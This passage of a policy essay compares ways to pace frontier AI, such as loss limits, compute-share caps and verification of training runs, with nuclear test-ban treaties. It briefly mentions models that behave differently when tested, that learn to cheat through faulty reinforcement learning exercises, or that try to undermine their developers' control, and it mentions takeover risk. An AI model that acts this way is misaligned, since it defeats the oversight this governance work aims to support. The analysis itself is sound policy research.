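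That may not be far off. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. One of the recent models had a loss of about 0.76. Getting from there to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

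The acceleration could partly be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern about the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of test text was small.

The strongest point in favour of a loss limit is that, unlike a compute limit, it does not weaken as algorithms improve. A more efficient algorithm lets developers train a more capable model with the same compute, but it also lowers the model's loss and so brings it closer to the loss limit. Mowshowitz quotes an employee of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers loss to compute for this reason.

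### Whether companies could share a loss limit

Loss figures from different companies are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, so that their total loss over the page is the same, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. If the first model averages 0.76 per token, the second averages 0.76 × 1,000 / 1,300 = 0.58. If the limit were a minimum loss of 0.68 per token, only the second model would break it.

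Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion. The companies would also need to test on the same text, because OpenAI used a sample of its own code, and code is easier to predict than poetry. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could put together a shared set of text fairly easily. They seem right, as long as the text stays secret enough that nobody trains on it.

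Cheating is a bigger worry. Larsen and his colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It would give zero probability to every Z in the test text, so its measured loss would be infinite and no limit would ever apply to it. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could train on data that raised the loss in subtler ways. It could also change its training method for good reasons, such as having the model predict several tokens at once, and auditors would struggle to tell whether it was gaming the limit.

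### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The best-supported drawback of using loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own index of overall capability. The scores below come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), and the approximate losses from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on an AI-written Japanese news site.

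| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from elsewhere. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have held back very little of that progress.

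Kaplan also objects that a company could game the measure at almost no cost, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong.

He also worries that if only pretraining were restricted, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of exercises in this kind of training, and a badly designed one can reward a model for cheating. The company has evidence that faulty exercises contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also points out that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

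The PTBT similarly pushed testing underground, where the pace of tests increased. But underground tests were at least safer for the public than atmospheric ones. If Kaplan is right, a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards the more dangerous method.

Kaplan would keep loss as a measure but also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These three additions are closer to what people fear, but they are much harder to define precisely than loss, which is an average of logarithms. Kaplan and Pachocki each work for a company that the limits would bind.

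Larsen and his colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still support a loss limit. They think reinforcement learning could plausibly turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. In their view, this makes the limit incomplete but not harmful, because a first common standard would make others easier to add.

Larsen and his colleagues mainly worry that unused progress would build up while the limit held. Researchers would keep discovering better algorithms, and a company that broke the limit, or waited for it to end, could apply them all at once. The Soviet Union did something like this when it ended the test moratorium in 1961. They still think a delay is worth having unless the harm from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would prefer to limit work on pretraining algorithms as well.

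### The share of compute spent on capabilities

Limiting how companies use their computing power would slow the discovery of new algorithms as well as the rest of AI development. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they allocate their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then shift much of that computing power away from making AI more capable.

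A company would first log every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the hours, and the code or model involved. It would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work, and estimate how much of the hardware had been idle. The company might publish the result every two weeks, along with descriptions of about thirty randomly chosen projects that it had classed as other work.

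In their illustrative example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. After the shift, it spends 19% on capabilities research and 51% on customers, and the shares for safety research and misuse-screening software nearly triple. Companies could therefore keep selling AI, and even sell more of it, which a ban on large training runs would not allow for long.

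In a blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use this term for the point when AI systems improve AI so fast that humans lose control of its progress. They say a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the time to set up something more durable.

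Simple arithmetic suggests the delay would be short. In the example, capabilities work takes up 66% of compute, including a small part of customer traffic that the company later trains on. Cutting that to 15% reduces it by a factor of 4.4. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, the remaining compute would do as much after about ten months as the original amount did before the cut. The cut would also slow the search for efficiency, so the real delay could be longer. But the cap is a percentage, so it allows more compute as a company buys more chips. If total compute doubled every year, 15% would amount to as many chips as the original 66% in a little over two years.

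Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version of their audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. Companies could rent computers without telling the auditor, or label capabilities work as something else. They argue that additional measures could keep the error at around 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might really be spending 21%, or 40% over the cap. That would weaken the limit without making it useless. The estimate is untested, and they say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

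Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, how much AI research AI systems do on their own, and how well people oversee AI agents. Publishing the share of compute given to an activity, or the share of research done by AI, is a much smaller step than capping it, but it would give auditors practice.

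### Defining capabilities work

The scheme needs a line between capabilities work and other work, but AI development has no equivalent of the supercritical chain reaction to mark it. A safety researcher who finds a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably has also made a better product. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, but concede that the term is hard to define precisely.

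In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the listed activities must slow AI progress substantially, even when companies redescribe their work to escape the definition. Reasonable experts must also agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

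Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield reject that definition because they want companies to be able to use spare compute for safety research, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. In unclear cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss useful capabilities work. They also ignore activities that need little computing.

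That last choice makes the rules simpler, but it is risky if good ideas can be found with little compute. An algorithm that a researcher works out with pencil and paper, or in a few small experiments, uses almost no compute and may advance AI more than a large training run. Westover and Sheffield assume that most progress still needs large experiments. That has been true so far, but it may change as AI systems get better at choosing which experiments to run.

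Nuclear negotiators were also tempted to define the restricted activity broadly, but they mostly did not. The CTBT does not cover test preparations, and the weapons laboratories based their later work on subcritical experiments and computer models, which it permits. A narrow definition of AI capabilities work would be easier to apply, but it would encourage developers to shift to the work it still allowed.

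### Measured capability and release

Governments could also limit a model's abilities, which are what people worry about most directly. One difficulty is that capability has no natural unit. o3's score of 149, compared with GPT-4o's 127, means that it did better on many tests, but not that it was 17% more capable. A different set of tests would change the spacing between scores. A test also stops distinguishing between models once they answer nearly every question correctly, so the people who run the index have to keep adding harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

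A developer can measure capability only after building at least part of the model. Unlike a hydrogen bomb, whose yield is the same whether or not anyone measures it, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Pachocki expects this to become more common.

Release is much easier to observe, since anyone can see whether a company sells a model. But release comes after development, so banning it would be like banning the deployment of warheads while still allowing tests. The loss curve that Anthropic published in December included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scored far above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If AI speeds up AI research, such models can matter long before their release.

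For this reason, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, including those of internal models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does want laws that set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. Another option is to require a waiting period between training a model and using it, and Dean and Larsen think their compute disclosures could help auditors check compliance. Finished models would accumulate during the wait, much as unused algorithms would under a loss limit.

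### The candidates compared with a limit on yield

The scores below are rough judgements. The last column asks whether a fixed limit would go on restricting the same thing as technology improved.

| What to limit | Distinct event? | Does progress depend on it? | Signals across borders? | Few civilian uses? | Keeps its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test explosions | Yes | Largely, for new designs | Yes, except for very small tests | Yes | Yes |
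| Training compute | Mostly, but developers can split or extend a run | Yes, but a given result needs less each year | No | No | No |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, a figure for each pretrained model | Partly, as it leaves out reinforcement learning | No | No | Mostly, if nobody games it |
| Share of compute spent on capabilities | No, the work never stops | Yes | No | Partly, as it spares services to customers | Partly, as total compute grows |
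| Measured capability | No | It is the progress itself | Only after release | No | No, as tests go out of date |
| Release | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Release is the only candidate for an AI limit that outsiders can easily observe, but limiting it would restrict development the least. Every other row depends on information that only the developer has. Seismologists could estimate the yield of a Soviet test without Soviet help, badly at first and later fairly well, but nobody outside OpenAI could have worked out GPT-4.5's loss.

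The limit on test yields did not stop the United States from developing warheads that exceeded it. In the late 1980s the country put into service a submarine warhead with a yield usually given as 455 to 475 kilotons, though it had tested nothing that large since the limit took effect in 1976. Designers tested at reduced yield and calculated the rest. The kiloton remained a stable unit for monitoring the treaty, but the laboratories learned to do more within the limit.

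AI developers also learn to do more within a fixed amount of compute, but much faster. The TTBT's limit was still worth monitoring after sixteen years. At a sixfold efficiency gain each year, a compute cap would after the same period allow a training run equivalent to one using nearly three trillion times as much compute at the start. That figure is too large to take literally, but it shows that the cap would need constant revision. The superpowers negotiated the TTBT in five weeks and took sixteen years to bring it into force, and neither pace would be promising for revising a limit on AI.

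## How could a limit on AI training be checked?

Governments can already find the largest data centres from outside, but they can't see what the chips inside are doing. To check a limit on training, they would need a count of the world's AI chips, a way to tell what the chips in known data centres are computing, and some confidence that nobody was training models in hidden ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort.

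### How many chips a training run needs

The difficulty depends mostly on how low the limit is. Researchers often count AI hardware in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip that draws about 700 watts and can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a realistic figure is about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip would perform:

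(4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

Dividing a training run's total computation by that number gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 90 days. In the table, the lower power figure covers only the chips, and the higher one doubles it to include servers, networking and cooling.

| Size of run | Chips for 90 days | Power | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
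| 10^26 | 32,000 | 22–45 MW | Probably |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | 8,000 | 6–11 MW | Perhaps |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.2–0.5 MW | Probably not |
| 10^22 | 3 | 2–5 kW | No |

The last column follows estimates by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also assume that each chip does about two and a half times as much useful work as in the table, which would reduce the table's counts to 13,000 chips for 10^26 operations and 130 for 10^24.

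Ten thousand chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Outside observation might therefore be enough to enforce a limit of 10^26, but a run could exceed a limit of 10^24 about thirtyfold before outsiders could expect to find the site. Nuclear monitoring is much more sensitive. The IMS can identify an explosion of about 500 tonnes, one three-hundredth of the TTBT's limit. A seismometer also records the test itself, whereas a satellite picture of a data centre shows only that somebody could be training a model there.

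A violator could also use fewer chips for longer. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 operations in a month, but it would need almost eight years to reach 10^26, and by then the model would be far out of date.

### From Baker's study to later proposals

In 2023 Baker examined how states had checked three kinds of nuclear agreement: promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, American and Soviet limits on arsenals, and test bans. He found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind. Some weaker, earlier systems failed, mostly because they concentrated on sites governments had declared. Iraq came close to building a bomb while international inspectors were visiting its declared facilities, and the shock led governments to greatly strengthen inspections.

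Baker estimated that the data-centre visits required by his chip-based scheme would cost about as much as the nuclear inspections that states already accept, or less. He recommended developing secure, affordable chip mechanisms and setting up a small, incomplete inspection system early, because each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one.

Later researchers relied less on the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, five of which governments could use without the other side's permission: satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use devices attached from outside,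 and three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and spying. Governments could begin before manufacturers redesigned anything, because engineers could fit some of the outside devices to existing chips and whistleblower programmes need no new technology.

Several mediocre layers can add up to a good system. If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. But a device in a declared data centre records nothing about a secret one. If only whistleblowers, interviews and spies could expose a secret site, all three would miss it one time in eight.

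Harack and colleagues were deliberately pessimistic. They assumed that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that an agreement might have to cover secret military uses of AI. This makes their conclusion more encouraging, but AI could change a lot in five years. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a result that took 32,000 chips at the start would take about four by the end.

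### Counting chips from the factory

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed giving every advanced AI chip a unique number and recording its owners in a register. Auditors would visit randomly chosen owners to confirm that they still had their chips. The register would show how much training each country could do, but not how anyone was using the chips.

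Chips should be easier to track than nuclear equipment in one respect, which is that fewer companies make them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas Belfield found that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan produces about 90% of those chips.

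Manufacturers and distributors already have sales records, but governments would have to build the register and find chips sold before it existed. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for three simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. China is also developing its own chip industry, and other countries would need access to its factories to be sure that every chip was counted.

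Scher and colleagues argue, in the 2026 conference version of their paper, that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not on their share of the total. They are replying to the objection that old chips hardly matter because new ones will soon greatly outnumber them. They are right if the limit is low. If a country had registered 99.9% of its million chips, the remaining thousand could carry out three runs of 10^24 operations each every 90 days.

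### Finding data centres by satellite and power use

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs heavy power lines, a substation and a lot of cooling equipment. Satellites can photograph all of these and measure the heat. A site with 32,000 chips would use about as much electricity as 20,000 to 40,000 American homes, while one with 320 would use no more than many ordinary factories.

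Governments already have the satellites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses satellite images to check countries' reports and plan visits. But images can't always show what a building is for. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use similar amounts of power to data centres, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit smelters to make sure nobody has converted them.

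Researchers still need a more accurate way to estimate the number of operations from power readings. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse readings may reveal only large violations. They also say that a determined government could disguise a site or divide its chips among several smaller sites. A monthly electricity total also doesn't show whether the chips trained a new model or served customers with an old one.

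### Usage logs and hardware attestation

Inspectors could use hardware attestation to check remotely which software a chip has loaded. The chip contains a secret digital key. When it starts up, it computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with the key. An inspector can then check the signature to confirm which program the chip loaded, provided that nobody has stolen the key or altered the chip. The chip could also keep a log of its work for inspectors to analyse later.

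Belfield describes a proposal that would reveal less. An auditor would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was busy but not what it was computing.

Some chips already have security features of this kind, which help protect their owners from hackers. Under a treaty, these features would have to work even if the owner was a government trying to defeat them. Scher and colleagues, drawing on earlier estimates by Aarne and colleagues, suggest that developing mechanisms this secure would take two to five years. If governments were already tracking existing chips, fitting the mechanisms to them might take another year or two.

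Devices outside the chips would reduce this dependence on the chipmaker. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which would copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Both sides would examine the taps before installation. Engineers still have to build and test suitable taps, and the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chips.

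A cruder method is to slow the connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than serving customers does, so slow cables would let a data centre run existing models but not train large ones. Scher and Thiergart give such limits particular attention in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Reinforcement learning makes training harder to separate from serving customers, because much of it consists of running the model, which is nearly the same computation.

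### Recomputing samples of declared work

Inspectors could also check a developer's account of a training run by repeating small parts of the run. The developer would regularly save a copy of the model during training, along with the code and data used to get from each copy to the next. Inspectors would pick some pairs of consecutive copies at random, rerun the training from the earlier copy and check whether the result matched the later one.

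If a fraction *f* of the stretches were false and the inspectors checked *n* of them, their chance of finding at least one false stretch would be about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 1% were false, checking 300 stretches would expose the deception about 95% of the time. For a run of 10,000 stretches, this would mean repeating only 3% of the original computing.

Developers can already save copies of a model and rerun parts of its training, but harder problems remain before rivals could rely on this. Computers may produce slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so inspectors have to decide how much difference to accept. Baker and colleagues also want better tests for code and data designed to pass the check dishonestly. The two sides would need computers they both trusted, and Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data centre that could run the checks without revealing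 the model to the inspectors.

Repeating declared work can't show whether the chips did anything else. To check that, inspectors would have to add up all the declared work and compare the total with what the data centre could have done, using power meters and other sensors. A site that can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days could carry out a forbidden run of 10^24 with 1% of its capacity, so the accounts would have to be accurate to within 1%. The 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve in audited company disclosures would be much too large.

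### Inspectors

Inspectors could count chips, check meters and seals, and look inside suspicious buildings, where a large data centre would be unmistakable. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear inspection offers plenty of experience to draw on. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Governments would have to recruit and train an equivalent force for AI and agree on what it could examine and how to protect secrets.

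A low limit requires inspectors or sealed instruments at large sites all the time, not just occasional visits. A declared site with 100,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours, and the owner could then copy the trained model to another computer and delete the original before any inspector arrived. CTBT inspectors would have up to six days to reach a suspected nuclear test site, but they could still look for radioactive debris underground.

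In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) doubt that nuclear methods will transfer to AI. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI researchers have no comparable measurement to show in advance that a system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to a limit on what models can do, but a weaker one to a limit on compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity.

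### Protected whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project could expose it even if every instrument missed it. Two case studies in *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) show how much outsiders have depended on informants. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty that had no formal inspections.

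Some governments already reward whistleblowers, at least within their own countries. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. An AI agreement would also need safe ways to report to a foreign or international body, and asylum for people who use them. Wasil and colleagues also suggest interviewing employees regularly, in case their government stops them from contacting anyone.

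The chance that someone exposes a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 500 people each had a 0.5% chance of speaking up in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 92%. With 20 people, it would be 10%. The real chances would probably be lower, because a government would choose people it trusted. Secret projects may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research.

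### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues combine nearly all these methods in the fullest published test case. Their draft aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. It sets these limits on training:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is banned. For models that already exist, further training above 10^23 is banned too.
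- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers must submit their code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods from an approved list.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without permission.

The ban is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes other proposals with limits in the same broad range. Miotti and Wasil would allow training above 10^24 operations only in a single international institution. Bilge would set that threshold at 10^23 and prohibit training above 2.5 × 10^25 until adequate safeguards existed. The higher limit would be easier to monitor, since reaching it in 90 days would take about 8,000 chips.

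Under the MIRI draft, owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have 120 days to place them in declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Owners could still use their chips remotely to run existing models. Sixteen H100s would need almost five years to perform 10^24 operations, or two years by the draft's higher estimate of chip performance.

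The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic even on the paper's own timetable. Authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those of more than 1,000 by day 10, those of more than 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The largest sites hold most of the chips, so the early stages would still cover a large share of them.

Another weakness is that either superpower could block an inspection of itself. Inspectors could visit a suspected secret site only if a council, made up at first of the United States and China, agreed unanimously. They would then get access within 24 hours. In 1946, Baruch had tried to prevent a similar veto over punishments. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can't refuse an inspection of a suspected site. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by letting the United States and China each run their own intelligence operations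 to check compliance, and by allowing sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes. A veto would look very suspicious, but the other side would still have to decide what to do without having seen the site.

The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given result falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a single chip could do after two and a half years what 16 could do at the start. With the newer estimate of a sixth, it would take about a year and a half. If this trend continued, inspectors might eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

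They would check the research ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. But they concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue some alternative approaches to AI and would be very hard to notice. The compute limit therefore depends on a research ban that is much harder to verify than the limit itself.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would have drawbacks. The world would give up some benefits of better AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and companies and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and governments could abuse the power to monitor training and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think racing to build superintelligence is far more dangerous, and they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction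 as unacceptable. Someone who thought the risk was much smaller could reasonably reject the agreement even if every check worked.

They believed in 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but that delay would weaken it. One reason is that they mainly wanted to prevent the training of new models, because existing ones did not clearly seem able to advance AI research very much. If existing models can do substantial research, inspectors also have to monitor how people use them, which is much harder.

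### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently begun to admit outside assessors voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

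The OpenAI assignments are fairly short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors, during both training and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

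Assessors working inside the company can see problems that arise long before a model is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it does such work, but the argument seems sound.

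OpenAI has promised more access than it has so far given. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to give them the same access as employees. OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. But Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under, which should help readers judge how far to trust its findings.

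*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for raising serious concerns. Pilots of six weeks and four months fall well short of continuous assessment. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo itself warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings barely affect a company's decisions.

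Apollo and Transluce are studying how models behave, not how much compute OpenAI uses to train them. Assessors inside a company also cannot search the rest of the country for hidden data centres, and a rival government would have little reason to trust people the company chose. But the pilots fit Baker's advice to start with a limited system. If governments later agree on a training limit, they will find it easier to inspect companies that have already worked out how to let outsiders examine their models and records.

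## Does checking compliance reveal too much to be acceptable?

Sometimes it does. Inspectors looking for a violation also see other things at the site, and a government may prefer no agreement to revealing them. But secrecy doesn't always rule out close inspection. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. For AI, a lot depends on whether inspectors could check the size of a training run without learning much else.

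### When an agreement is possible

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so rarely let inspectors go wherever they like. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money if they all armed less. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, but a state can remove that fear by allowing unrestricted inspections.

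Their answer is that inspections have to meet two requirements. They must make detection likely enough that cheating doesn't pay. They also must not reveal so many weaknesses that the inspecting side would rather exploit them than keep the agreement. If *m* is the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, and *s* is the highest that is safe for the inspected side, an agreement that relies on inspections is possible only when:

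*m* ≤ *s*

Coe and Vaynman derive both limits from a bargaining model, but a simpler version shows how they work. Suppose a state gains *G* from cheating if nobody notices and loses *L* if it is caught. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches *m* = *G* / (*G* + *L*). With *G* = 30 and *L* = 20, *m* is 0.6.

Suppose the other side's satellites and spies would detect cheating with probability *u* even without inspections. Raising the chance of detection above *u* requires openness, which gives the inspecting side a military advantage of *c* per unit of extra detection. The inspecting side will keep an agreement worth *V* to it as long as the total advantage is no greater than *V*, so *s* = *u* + *V*/*c*. The table uses *V* = 10.

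| Situation | *u* | *c* | *m* | *s* | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few other secrets at the site | 0.30 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Many other secrets at the site | 0.30 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | No |
| Many other secrets, but better satellites | 0.45 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Yes |

If satellites alone reached 0.6, nobody would need inspectors. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This result assumes that the two sides can divide the benefits of an agreement in any proportion.

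### Palaces, battleships and silos

Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but his officials went on obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits they obstructed were to sensitive places such as his palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq is an extreme case, since most inspecting states aren't trying to overthrow the government they inspect.

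Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check the limits. Limits on aircraft and troops would have needed inspectors, and Britain didn't want inspectors. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and that Britain was safe only while other countries didn't know it. Ministers feared even friendly countries finding out, because France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

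Better satellites helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree on missile limits during the Cold War. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and Coe and Vaynman report that American officials privately didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. By 1972 both sides had satellites that could count missile silos, and they agreed on limits without inspections. The agreement limited launchers rather than the missiles themselves because the satellites could see launchers.

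According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The problem is therefore common in important cases, but this figure doesn't show how often it was the decisive reason negotiations failed, since such failures usually have several causes.

### Where AI data centres fit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. The first, distinguishability, is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Inspectors have to look more closely when it is low. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

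| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Missile silos: satellites can check them | Warships: satellites and spies, or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Uranium enrichment: close inspection, at a tolerable risk | Biotechnology: usually no agreement that states can check |

A technology can move between these groups. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and nuclear missiles. Later it put the missiles in silos and built larger rockets for space, which made the two easy to tell apart. Peaceful and hostile uses of satellites became harder to tell apart, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle.

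Civilian and military uranium enrichment look much alike, as American planners recognised in 1946, but inspectors in an enrichment plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only secrets about nuclear technology.

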